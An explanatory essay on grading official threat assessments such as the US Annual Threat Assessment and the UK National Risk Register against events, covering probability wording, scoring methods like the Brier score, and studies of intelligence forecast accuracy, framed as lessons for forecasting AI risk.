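# What the track record of official annual threat assessments teaches about forecasting AI risk

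## What do official threat assessments claim to predict?

An official threat assessment is a document in which a government describes the dangers it expects its country to face, usually with some indication of how serious or likely each one is. The American intelligence agencies jointly write the Annual Threat Assessment (ATA), a public report to Congress. The British government publishes the National Risk Register (NRR), the public version of a classified assessment that covers risks from terrorism to volcanic eruptions. Both series go back to the 2000s, so about two decades of official statements about the future can now be compared with what happened. People who assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have no comparable history of their own, which is the main reason to study these assessments. A fair comparison requires knowing what each document was meant to predict, and the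 NRR states that its scenarios are not predictions of what is most likely to happen.

### The Annual Threat Assessment

The ATA comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates American intelligence agencies such as the CIA. Sydney Seiler's commentary for the think tank CSIS, *The 2024 IC Annual Threat Assessment* (2024), traces the series to 2006, when John Negroponte, the first Director, issued the first edition. For years the Director issued it only by custom. TIME noted in 2020 that no law required the Director to present the assessment to Congress or to publish an unclassified version.

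Custom proved a weak guarantee of the annual hearing. In January 2020, CNN (2020) reported that the format of that year's hearing was in doubt after the agencies had pushed to drop its public part. Responsible Statecraft (2020) reported that the hearing had still not taken place at the end of July, and that the last one in the usual form was in January 2019.

Congress responded that December with section 617 of the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2021, which added a permanent requirement to the U.S. Code under the heading *Annual reports on worldwide threats*. By the first Monday in February each year, the Director must send the intelligence and armed services committees an assessment of worldwide threats to national security, prepared in coordination with the heads of the agencies. The report must be unclassified, though the Director may add a classified annex to protect sources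 and methods. If the committees ask, the Director must also testify in open session, and a closed session can follow for matters that can't be discussed in public. The deadline has not always been met. The 2026 edition used information up to 14 March, nearly six weeks after the statutory date.

The National Intelligence Council, a body within ODNI whose officers each cover a region or a subject, drafts the annual assessment. The foreword to ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) gives the purpose as "strategic warning and U.S. decision advantage," and the introduction limits the scope to the most direct and serious threats "primarily during the next year." But ODNI also includes threats where early attention might prevent something worse, and some of its estimates reach much further. When Director Tulsi Gabbard presented the 2026 edition to senators, in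 remarks printed in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), she estimated that the number of missiles threatening the United States would grow from more than 3,000 now to more than 16,000 by 2035.

Most of the ATA is description in ordinary prose. The U.S. Intelligence Community's website calls it a summary of "current threats," and many of its judgments concern the present, even when they include a probability word. Gabbard's statement that al-Qaeda "probably" has between 15,000 and 28,000 members is an estimate of a fact that nobody can observe directly. Her statement that China will "likely" try to create the conditions for eventually uniting with Taiwan without a war is a forecast. Other statements are conditional, such as when she told senators that if a hostile regime survives in Iran, it will begin a yearslong effort to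 rebuild its missile and drone forces. The question of whether the ATA was right covers all of these kinds of statements.

Readers also look for meaning in the order of topics, but officials have described that order differently over the years. In 2012 the Director told Congress that it was "virtually impossible to rank" threats by long-term importance (Iran Watch, 2012). The next year's statement "leads with cyber" and stresses the subject's importance (Council of American Ambassadors, *Worldwide Threat Assessment*). Director Dan Coats cautioned in both *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (Coats, 2018) and *2019 Worldwide Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Coats, 2019) that the order "does not necessarily indicate the relative importance or magnitude of the threat." Daniel Flitton, of the Lowy Institute in Australia, noted the disclaimer in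 2018 but thought the ranking mattered anyway. In 2026 Gabbard said the agencies had followed the priorities of the President's National Security Strategy, starting with the homeland. The order is therefore best read as a sign of what a government wants attention paid to, which can change when the government does, and it carries no information about probability. The 2026 edition puts migration before weapons of mass destruction, but one cannot infer from this that the agencies think a migration surge is more likely than a nuclear test.

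The Department of Homeland Security issues a separate Homeland Threat Assessment. Liberty Nation News (2026) contrasted that assessment's focus on domestic violent extremists with the ATA's much broader view.

### Words for probability

When American analysts want to express a probability, they have to choose from a fixed vocabulary. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, defines seven probability bands and gives two interchangeable sets of terms for them.

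| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

On this scale, Gabbard's forecast about China and Taiwan meant a probability of 55 to 80 percent. The directive separates likelihood from confidence, which is the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment. An analyst may think an event very likely but have low confidence in that estimate because it depends on a single source. Analysts are not allowed to state both in the same sentence, because readers tend to confuse them.

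The need for fixed meanings is old. In a survey that the CIA published as *Def of Estimative Expressions*, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers stated what such words meant to them. They agreed reasonably well on "likely" and "probable," but not on "possible" or many verb forms. That gap remains because the scale covers only the listed terms, and many of the ATA's statements about the future use others. Gabbard, for example, used a phrase that matches no band on the scale when she told the senators that Pakistan's missile program "potentially could include" intercontinental missiles able to reach the United States.

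Under the directive, analysts must also keep their judgments free of any preference for a particular policy and explain how a major judgment agrees with or differs from what they published before. ODNI tells them not to avoid difficult judgments merely to lower the risk of being wrong.

### Strategic and tactical warning

ODNI gives "strategic warning" as the purpose of the ATA. Jack Davis, a CIA veteran who wrote on analytic method for the agency's Sherman Kent Center, distinguished this from tactical warning, which is notice of a specific incident: who will strike, at what target, when and how (Davis 2003). Strategic warning is notice of a change in the level or character of a danger. It relies mostly on inference, and it has to come well before any sign of a particular attack, while there is still time to change budgets, laws or defenses. American officials have not always used the term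 this way. According to *Strategic Warning*, an older article on the CIA's website, they for years treated warning as a judgment that an attack was imminent, which is close to Davis's tactical warning.

Davis compared the policymaker to a homeowner who cannot know when a burglar will come but can put up lights, fit better locks and install an alarm. Each of these reduces the damage from a burglary that nobody foresaw, but the homeowner has to pay for them without being sure that a burglar will ever come. Davis concluded that the goal of warning is to "maximize damage limitation not predictive accuracy." This makes such documents harder to grade, because a good strategic warning may prompt preparations that deter the attack.

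An unclassified annual report can hardly provide tactical warning, so it would be unfair to fault the ATA for missing the date of an attack. But it is reasonable to ask whether its readers learned in time that a kind of danger was growing.

### The National Risk Register

The NRR is an emergency planning document. The British government first published it in 2008 as the public counterpart of what is now the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It is not annual, and recent editions date from 2020, 2023, January 2025 and July 2026. Since the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), officials have reassessed individual risks internally and more regularly instead of revising them all at once. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is written for people who plan for emergencies in businesses, voluntary bodies and public services.

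Each risk in the assessments has an owner, a department or other public body that must estimate how likely the risk is and how much harm it would do. The Cabinet Office, the department at the center of government, supplies the common method and questions the results. Internal guidance for an earlier version of the classified assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) made public, shows how risks were selected. Departments generally needed evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of the event in the coming year or, for an attack, credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to carry it out and that the country was vulnerable. A cross-government steering group then discussed each new proposal. Officials could leave a risk out because its consequences resembled those of a more likely one. They could also leave it out because there was not enough evidence to assess it,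 which matters for any danger without a precedent.

For accidents and natural hazards, risk owners estimate likelihood from data, modeling and expert judgment. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that, for attacks, assessors weigh the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, then use a British scale of probability words to turn the result into a percentage. This scale does not exactly match the American one. "Unlikely" means 25 to 35 percent on the British scale and 20 to 45 percent on the American scale.

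The percentage is the chance that the event happens at least once within two years for malicious risks, or within five years for all others. It then becomes a score from 1 to 5. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) lengthened the period for non-malicious risks on the grounds that assessors could look further ahead with confidence where no adversary was involved; malicious threats change faster. Because the periods differ, the same score can mean different yearly chances. The last two columns below convert the bands into yearly chances, assuming for simplicity that the chance is the same every year.

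| Score | Chance within the period | Per year, malicious (2 years) | Per year, other (5 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 25% | over 13.4% | over 5.6% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 2.5–13.4% | 1.0–5.6% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.2–1.0% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.1–0.5% | 0.04–0.2% |
| 1 | under 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.04% |

So a cyberattack and a flood can both score 4 even when one should be expected more than twice as often as the other.

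The bands also show that the NRR is meant for unlikely events. It has three scores below 5 percent, where the American directive has one pair of terms. It has only one score above 25 percent, so events with a 30 percent and a 90 percent chance get the same score. The government says this is because everything in the underlying assessment is relatively unlikely.

Impact also gets a score from 1 to 5. Owners rate the harm along seven dimensions: human welfare, public behavior, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. The Cabinet Office combines the ratings and plots each risk on a grid of likelihood against impact. Panels from industry, charities, universities and government review the entries, and hundreds of experts contributed to the 2022 assessment behind the 2023 edition. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026)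 puts the total at 87 single risks and 8 linked scenarios. These are acute risks, meaning sudden events that call for an emergency response. The government counts climate change and AI as chronic risks, meaning lasting pressures, and analyzes those in a separate document.

### The reasonable worst case

An owner scores one version of a risk, the reasonable worst-case scenario. The UK government defines this as the worst plausible form the risk could take, after setting aside highly unlikely variations. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. According to the internal guidance, departments used this standard because if each picked its own scenario, the government might compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another.

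The likelihood score therefore applies to the specific scenario, not to the hazard in general. Britain has floods at least every few years, but a flood of that size in a big city is much rarer. Officials choose a sample of scenarios to represent the consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or loss of power, so that one set of preparations can serve for several causes. The government may therefore have planned for the consequences of an emergency that does not appear in the NRR.

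British and American claims can differ widely, as they do on infectious disease. Gabbard told senators in March 2026 that diseases endemic to Africa continued to appear in new regions and threatened to spill over. She described a direction of change but gave no probability, size or date. Four months later, the UK government put the chance of a catastrophic pandemic, in which up to half the population falls ill, at between 5 and 25 percent over five years. That estimate is much more explicit, but it applies to a planning scenario, which officials chose as a hard and plausible test of the country's preparations rather than as a prediction of what the next pandemic will be like.

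## How can a list of threats be checked against events?

Grading a list of threats starts with defining hits, misses and false alarms. A hit is an event that officials listed before it happened, a miss is a major event they left out, and a false alarm is a threat they presented as likely that did not materialize in the period they had in mind. In principle, officials also deserve credit for leaving out wars and epidemics that never happened, but these can't be counted like a weather forecaster's correct predictions of dry days.

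Hits mean little by themselves, because a longer list gets more of them. The 2026 NRR has 87 single risks. An edition with 800 would leave out fewer of the next decade's disasters, but it would also give planners less idea of where to spend their money. False alarms are hard to identify, because an official who gives a danger a 3 percent chance expects it not to happen, and a year without it doesn't make the estimate wrong. Misses are also hard to judge, at least in Britain, where the Cabinet Office picks representative risks instead of trying to list them all. An unlisted disaster is a miss if the NRR is treated as a forecast, but the planning may still have worked.

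Agencies have seldom tried to keep such a tally. *Evaluating Intelligence* (2009) recounts how a three-year effort in the 1950s to check American intelligence estimates against events failed. Sherman Kent, who led the office that wrote the estimates, wrote that his analysts were immensely relieved when the CIA let the project lapse. According to Policy Options, intelligence organizations still hardly ever track their forecasts this way, partly because it takes so much time. Some practitioners also think accuracy is the wrong standard. Richard Kerr, a former deputy head of the CIA, led a review that found about three in four American judgments correct, but he preferred to judge intelligence by its usefulness to policymakers, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts. Usefulness is a fair standard, but policymakers still need a tally, because they can hardly decide how far to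 rely on a warning without knowing how often such warnings come true. *Assessing estimative accuracy* treats accuracy as only one component of quality and argues that agencies could measure it without greatly changing how analysts work.

### Wording that no event can refute

Director Gabbard's remark that Pakistan's missile program "potentially could include" intercontinental missiles would be true whether or not Pakistan ever built one. Similarly, the UK government writes in its guide to the 2026 National Risk Register that hostile activity by other states can "increase the likelihood that the UK could be pushed rapidly into crisis." Neither war nor peace would show this claim to be wrong, because the government doesn't state the likelihood before or after the increase, and it is only the likelihood that a crisis could happen.

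Vague words also let people reinterpret a forecast after the event. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, retells an example from the Bay of Pigs invasion. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately thought that a force of Cuban exiles had about a 30 percent chance of toppling Fidel Castro. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success," and he took this as encouragement. The general who drafted the phrase had meant something close to "not too good." If the invasion had succeeded, the same words would have looked like a good forecast. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, expect that forecasters will tend to remember their own "fair chance" as a low probability if the event did not happen and as a high one if it did.

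A missing deadline has a similar effect. Stratfor, a private intelligence company, forecast in 2006 that the crisis over Iran's nuclear program would probably end with Tehran "eventually backing down." Because the forecast has no date, it can never fail. It is also unclear what would fulfill it, since after a negotiated settlement each side could say that the other had backed down. The ATA focuses on the coming year, which gives many of its statements a rough deadline. For the rest, the grader has to choose one, and a later deadline can turn a false alarm into a hit.

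Some categories are so broad that some event will always fit them. In 2019 the Welsh government's register of risks to its own work gave no specific attention to pandemic influenza. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19, found that officials had tried to cover every type of civil emergency with the term "disruption event." A hospital manager could not have learned from that entry what to buy or whom to train, even if a generous reading would say that officials foresaw the pandemic. Before counting an entry as a hit, it helps to ask which emergencies it would have excluded.

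Researchers can repair some of this vagueness after the fact. Lehner and colleagues took fourteen published documents, including the main judgments of two American National Intelligence Estimates, and extracted 237 forecast events, leaving out any that depended on a condition. Several readers then estimated the probability each document implied for its events, setting aside their own beliefs, and the researchers averaged the estimates. Where a document gave no time period, the researchers supplied one. People who had seen neither the documents nor the probabilities then looked up whether each event had happened.

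The method worked better on some statements than on others. In a 2007 estimate on Iraq, analysts wrote that Syria was giving refuge to exiled members of Iraq's former ruling party. Three readers put the implied chance that this would continue at 90, 95 and 70 percent, and both raters found that it had. The analysts also described Turkey as determined to eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. The readers put the implied chance that Turkey would do so at 70, 30 and 50 percent, and the raters disagreed about whether it had. Across all the documents, the team could settle only 187 of the 237 events. When two raters both reached a verdict, they agreed 79 percent of the time. So even a careful outsider will fail to grade about a fifth of such statements and will have some doubt about others.

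### Prevented events and planning scenarios

A harder objection is that a good warning may stop the event. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, recorded this complaint from intelligence analysts. They said outsiders rarely learn whether policymakers acted on a forecast and prevented what it described, so a non-event might be evidence of either an accurate or an inaccurate forecast. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, quotes an older remark that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms." The British ratings have the same ambiguity, because the government attributes some changes in the 2026 NRR to its own efforts to prevent and deter threats.

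The objection that a warning may have prevented the event is strongest for deliberate attacks, because the adversary can notice the defender's preparations and give up. It hardly applies to volcanic eruptions or solar storms, which no warning can prevent, although preparation may reduce the damage. Even with attacks, prevention usually leaves evidence, such as arrests, troop movements or new defenses. Anyone who says that a warning averted an attack should be able to point to such evidence, though some of it may be secret. If every non-event could count as a success, the list would be as hard to refute as a statement that something "could" happen. Misses are firmer evidence than apparent false alarms, because prevention cannot explain why an event happened without a warning.

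A warning can also succeed without preventing anything. Ikani counts the American warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 as a full success, because they described the attack in detail and the Biden administration accepted them. The French and German governments were not convinced. Ikani therefore grades the quality of the analysis, its delivery, and its reception by politicians separately, each on a scale from full success to complete failure. The quality of the analysis is the easiest of the three to judge from the text of an annual assessment.

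British planning scenarios raise a different problem, since officials say that they are not predictions. Hallett recounts that Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, was already uneasy that people would read them as predictions. The disclaimer applies to the description of a scenario but not to its probability, because saying that an event has a 5 to 25 percent chance of happening within five years is a forecast in the ordinary sense. That forecast is hard to check because a grader must decide what counts as the event. The river flooding scenario lasts two weeks, for example, and it is unclear whether a ten-day flood in the same city would be close enough.

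### Hindsight

The choice of events can determine the result of the check. Scholars of intelligence have concentrated on famous surprises such as Pearl Harbor, the Yom Kippur War and the September 11 attacks, while successes attract less attention and often stay classified. A sample made up only of surprises will show the agencies failing, however often they succeeded in other cases. Chan (1979), in *The Intelligence of Stupidity*, warned that such retrospective case studies contain important biases and advised caution about the explanations they produce.

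The agencies' defenders have biases too. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) argued that analysts overestimate the quality of their past work while other people underestimate it. It attributed both errors mainly to how human memory and judgment work, and doubted that anyone could fully overcome them. Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge a decision. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. President Obama doubted at the time whether the intelligence was strong enough, and the raid's success does not prove that the risk was reasonable.

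Some evidence suggests that fixed procedures limit hindsight bias. Lehner and colleagues compared documents whose forecast periods were long over with three that their readers saw before the events. If knowing the outcomes had biased the readers, the older documents should have looked more accurate, but they did not. Three documents are a small sample, but the result suggests that people can grade old forecasts without letting the outcomes sway them.

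### What one pandemic can show

A single outcome may reveal very little about a forecast, even if the wording is clear, the deadline is fixed and nobody has cheated. In 2018 a senior British official, Clara Swinson, told the incoming health secretary, Matt Hancock, that the chance of a pandemic was 3 percent in any given year. Officials had derived the figure from the three pandemics of the twentieth century.

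If the chance of a pandemic is *p* every year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 3 percent a year, that is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 percent, over five years and about 37 percent over fifteen. The table compares this with a lower and a higher yearly chance.

| Yearly chance | At least one in 5 years | At least one in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 14% |
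| 3% | 14% | 37% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% |

Covid-19 became a pandemic within two years of the briefing. At 3 percent a year, the chance of a pandemic that soon was about 6 percent. Events that unlikely do happen, and people look back at this particular briefing because a pandemic followed it. Over the five-year period that the NRR uses, a pandemic is about three times as probable at a yearly chance of 10 percent as at 3 percent. The pandemic is therefore evidence for the higher figure, but it doesn't show that 3 percent was wrong. Five years without a pandemic would have been even weaker evidence for the lower figure, because the chance of that is 86 percent under the official figure and 59 percent under the higher one.

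The official figure of 3 percent a year was uncertain, because three pandemics in a century are compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a long-run rate anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 percent a year. The briefing also paired the probability of one event with the impact of another. The 3 percent was the chance of any pandemic, including a mild one, while the 750,000 deaths that Swinson gave as the impact were for the reasonable worst case.

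Official estimates can differ with no prospect that events will soon show which is more accurate. The 2026 NRR gives its catastrophic pandemic scenario a 5 to 25 percent chance over five years. The UK Health Security Agency puts the chance of a pandemic from influenza or a new coronavirus above 25 percent, according to GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*. The two estimates may describe events of different severity, and both could remain plausible whether or not a pandemic occurs.

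### What a quiet year can show

A whole edition offers more evidence than a single entry, though less than one might expect. If an edition lists twenty independent risks and correctly gives each a 3 percent chance of happening in the coming year, the average number of events is 20 × 0.03 = 0.6, and the chance that none happens is 0.97²⁰, or 54 percent. If the officials were badly wrong and the true chance of each was 10 percent, the average would be two events, but the chance of none would still be 12 percent.

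| Events in the year | If each risk has a 3% chance | If each risk has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 12% |
| One | 34% | 27% |
| Two or more | 12% | 61% |

A year with no events therefore favors the officials' figure by between four and five to one. But even if a list understated every danger by more than a factor of three, about one year in eight would still pass without an event. A year with exactly one event would provide almost no evidence about which figure was right.

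Pooling helps because chance matters less as the number of forecasts grows. Ten such editions would contain 200 forecasts, and one would expect 6 events if the true chance was 3 percent and 20 if it was 10 percent. A grader who accepted the official figure after fewer than twelve events, and rejected it otherwise, would be wrong about 2 percent of the time in either case. Friedman and colleagues note that one cannot say much about an analyst who gave a losing candidate a 70 percent chance of winning, but that with many 70 percent forecasts one can check whether about 70 percent came true. Measures such as the Brier score, the average squared error of the stated probabilities, also become informative over many forecasts.

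Real lists are harder to pool than this imaginary one. Their risks are not independent, since a national power failure can cut off water and communications, and several listed events may then happen together. Successive editions of the NRR cover overlapping periods, so the same flood could count for or against more than one of them. The five-year periods for accidents and natural hazards in the editions since 2023 have not yet ended. The scoring bands are also so wide that a wide range of outcomes would look acceptable. For example, twenty risks in the band from 5 to 25 percent should produce between one and five events on average. The main obstacle with the ATA is that many of its statements have no probability to pool.

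### A test for the annual assessments

A score often can't be calculated for rare and severe events, but a grader can still compare the assessments with history without prejudging the result. The grader first fixes a list of major events before looking at the assessments, using a stated threshold such as deaths, economic damage or a large change in national policy. The list should include events that officials are known to have anticipated as well as notorious surprises. The grader then reads the last assessment published before each event. Searching every earlier edition would give the assessments too much credit, because twenty years of documents will mention almost anything.

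For each event, the grader records four things:

- **Name.** Did officials name the threat in terms narrow enough to exclude other emergencies?
- **Probability.** Did they give a number or a term from the fixed scale, and for what period?
- **Form.** Did they describe the kind of event that occurred, including its rough scale? A warning about a small outbreak is only a partial hit if a pandemic follows.
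- **Prominence.** Did the threat lead the document or occupy much of it, or did it get one sentence near the end? This measures how much attention officials asked for.

Keeping the four answers separate is better than combining them into one grade, because an assessment may name a danger prominently but misjudge its form, or describe it well in a paragraph few people would notice. A strategic warning need not give the date or place of an attack, but one first published a few weeks before the event may come too late to change a budget or a law, even if it counts as a hit.

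In the second half of the test, the grader takes the threats that led each edition and looks up what followed within the stated period, or within a year if officials gave none. Without this step, agencies could score well by warning about everything. Many leading entries describe conditions, such as the growth of a rival's armed forces, so the grader has to identify an observable change that officials said was coming. Some warnings will be hits and others false alarms. If there is evidence that a government acted on a warning and the adversary then held back, the grader should record it as "possibly prevented." If the wording makes a warning impossible to judge, the grader should record that too, because it is a flaw in a list if its main warnings cannot be checked.

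## How accurate are intelligence forecasts when someone keeps score?

Few agencies score their own forecasts, but researchers have obtained and scored several large sets, and the results differ. Analysts in a Canadian office that recorded numerical probabilities were accurate and somewhat too cautious. American intelligence reports did badly against a prediction market, and officials who answered a large survey were far too confident. The studies tested different people on different questions, so the most relevant study is the one that most resembles an annual threat list.

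### A Canadian office that wrote down its numbers

The most detailed evidence comes from Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes assessments for senior officials across the government. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored forecasts that 15 of its analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. Alan Barnes directed the analysts' division at the time. David Mandel explained in Policy Options that Barnes had given the analysts a set of probability words with fixed numerical values, so that "very unlikely" meant 10 percent and "almost certain" meant 90 percent. The numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports, so readers saw just the words.

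The reports contained 3,881 judgments. About a quarter of these explained past or current events, and 15 percent were conditional forecasts, which left 2,315 unconditional forecasts. The analysts gave numerical probabilities for 1,943 of these and used words such as "could" or "might" for the rest. Two experts from outside the division looked up what had happened. They could not reach a clear verdict on about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, usually because the wording was too loose. After a few other exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained. In one, the analysts judged it very unlikely that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

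Excluding a few 50–50 calls, 94 percent of the forecasts were on the right side of even odds. The Canadian analysts also discriminated well between events that happened and events that did not, scoring 0.94 on the usual measure, the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that the analysts gave a randomly chosen event that happened a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Senior analysts scored higher than junior ones (0.951 against 0.909), and easier forecasts scored higher than harder ones (0.966 against 0.913).

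### What the Brier score contains

The Brier score combines discrimination and calibration in one number. An analyst who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of the individual scores. The Canadian forecasts averaged 0.074, whereas someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

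To see where a score comes from, researchers split it into three parts:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

For the Canadian forecasts, this is 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074.

The variance depends only on the share of forecast events that happened. If that share is *o*, the variance is *o*(1 − *o*), which is also the score of someone who gives every event the probability *o*. A variance of 0.240 means that about 40 percent or about 60 percent of the events happened. That is close to an even split, where the variance is highest and such a forecaster scores worst.

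The discrimination term is based on the share of events that happened among forecasts with the same stated probability. It is the average squared difference between each group's share and the overall share *o*, weighted by group size. The term is large when events in the 90 percent group happened much more often than events in the 10 percent group. The forecasts explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes (0.182 divided by 0.240).

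The calibration error uses the same groups. It is the average squared gap between the probability analysts stated and the share of events that happened. If 2 percent of the events in the 10 percent group had happened, that group's squared gap would be (0.10 − 0.02)² = 0.0064.

A forecaster can be good at calibration or discrimination without being good at both. Giving every event the base rate produces perfect calibration but doesn't distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't. If a forecaster instead gives 60 percent to everything that later happens and 40 percent to everything that doesn't, discrimination is perfect but calibration is poor, because the first group should have been at 100 percent and the second at 0.

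Leaving out the vaguest forecasts could have made the office look more accurate than it was, so Mandel and Barnes put them back in two tests. When they included the cases with unclear outcomes and gave those partial scores, the average score rose to 0.090. When they instead treated each "could" or "might" as a 50 percent forecast, it rose to 0.097. Both scores are still much better than 0.240.

### Too cautious, and how to correct it

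Most of the remaining calibration error came from underconfidence. The analysts' probabilities were too close to 50 percent, given how well they distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The median shortfall was 10.6 percentage points on harder questions and 4.4 on easier ones. It was 7.1 points on questions that mattered more to policymakers and 4.4 on those that mattered less. This pattern is unusual because people usually become overconfident on hard questions. Mandel and Barnes attribute it to accountability, since the analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and skeptical readers. The analysts made few forecasts between 40 and 60 percent, so they were not simply avoiding a judgment either way.

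Mandel and Barnes consider underconfidence the lesser fault in intelligence work, because overconfident analysts are wrong more often than they lead readers to expect. This is less clear for warnings, because if analysts say 60 percent when their evidence supports 75, a minister may put off an expensive precaution. Underconfidence was greatest on the questions most likely to lead to such a decision.

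A consistent bias can be corrected afterward. If *f* is the original forecast, the corrected forecast *t* is

*t* = *f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ)

The formula raises the betting odds of a forecast to the power *a*. An exponent of 1 changes nothing, and a larger exponent pushes every forecast away from 50 percent. For example, a forecast of 75 percent is odds of 3 to 1. With an exponent of 2.2, these become 3²·², or about 11 to 1, which is 92 percent. In the same way, 60 percent becomes 71 percent and 90 percent becomes 99 percent.

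Mandel and Barnes tried exponents from 1 to 3 and found that 2.2 gave the smallest calibration error. The mean deviation from perfect calibration, which they calculate as the square root of that error, fell from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. It fell to 4.6 points when they allowed only values on the office's own scale, so that analysts could have used the correction. Because the formula keeps the forecasts in the same order, it cannot help analysts distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. Mandel and Barnes also chose and tested the exponent on the same forecasts, so calibration would probably improve less on new ones. They advise other agencies to study their own records before making their forecasts more extreme.

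### Later Canadian studies and a Dutch one

The analysts may have scored well because they mostly forecast things that were easy to forecast. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, tested this on a larger set of 3,622 forecasts. They could translate the wording of 2,013 into probabilities, and again found very good calibration and discrimination, with underconfidence. The key judgments, which analysts put at the front of a report, were as accurate as the rest. If easy forecasts explained the result, the forecasts made with near certainty should have shown the best discrimination, but they showed worse discrimination than the less certain ones.

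These tests are evidence against the idea that a few trivial forecasts raised the average, but they don't show that the office's questions as a whole were as hard as those in other studies. The researchers could not code the other 1,609 forecasts, or 44 percent of the set. Even if all of these were treated as 50 percent forecasts, the office would have done much better than various guessing strategies. But the uncoded forecasts gave customers little useful information.

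Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this Canadian research. The forecasts were accurate and underconfident whether or not the analysts had assigned numbers themselves, so writing down a number does not seem to have made them accurate. The numbers mattered more for readers, because Mandel and Irwin found that the forecasts became substantially less accurate when users interpreted the probability words in their own way. The 2014 scores therefore measure the accuracy of what the analysts meant, and officials who read the finished reports probably received less accurate forecasts.

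Agencies more often check whether analysts followed good procedure than whether they were right. *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts* (Manger and van der Weide, 2025) compared the two in 105 reports that trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces wrote about real security questions. Raters scored each report from 0 to 21 on seven of the nine American standards for analysis, such as describing sources properly and considering alternatives. More rigorous reports were more likely to predict the outcome correctly, but rigor was only weakly related to the accuracy of the stated probabilities. Reports that ended in a 50–50 judgment were less rigorous than those that predicted correctly.

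The trainees used only open sources, and the more able among them may have been better at both procedure and prediction. Still, the weak relationship between the two is a reason to score outcomes directly. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue that American analysts would judge the future better if agencies brought forecasting methods closer to their existing analytic techniques, a claim that only a record of outcomes could test.

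### Experts and reports that did worse

Before the Canadian study, the best-known evidence about political forecasting was discouraging. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected numerical forecasts from political experts, many of them for periods of up to five years, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). By Mandel and Barnes's comparison, the best of these forecasters explained about 20 percent of the variation in outcomes, against 76 percent for the Canadian analysts. The experts were overconfident and did no better in their own specialties than on other subjects. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) reports Tetlock's finding that the experts later remembered their probabilities as 10 to 15 points closer to what had happened than they had been.

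The Canadian analysts had several advantages over Tetlock's experts. They forecast over shorter periods, and managers reviewed their work. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2017), Moore, Swift and colleagues add that Tetlock's experts had no reward for accuracy, no training in using probabilities and no prompt feedback. Mandel himself warned in *Policy Options* against treating the comparison as a clear victory for intelligence agencies.

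American intelligence reports are a harder test because they are finished products by specialists. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) examined 99 forecasts from 41 reports published between October 2012 and May 2014, each agreed on by analysts from several agencies. The researchers posted the forecasts as questions on a prediction market inside the US intelligence agencies, where participants bet points on events and the price served as the probability. Five experienced analysts also read the reports and stated the probability that each report implied. On average, the reports' implied probabilities were 41.6 percentage points away from the outcome, and the market's were 30.2 points away.

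Newer information does not seem to explain the market's lead. The questions were posted weeks or months after the reports appeared, but the lead was smallest where the delay was longest. The reports erred mainly by making events seem too likely. Of the 24 events they implied had about a 70 percent chance, 8 happened. Of the 22 at about 50 percent, only 2 did.

Stastny and Lehner also compared calibration errors across several studies. The last column below shows the square root of each error, which is a typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

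| Forecasts | Calibration error | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
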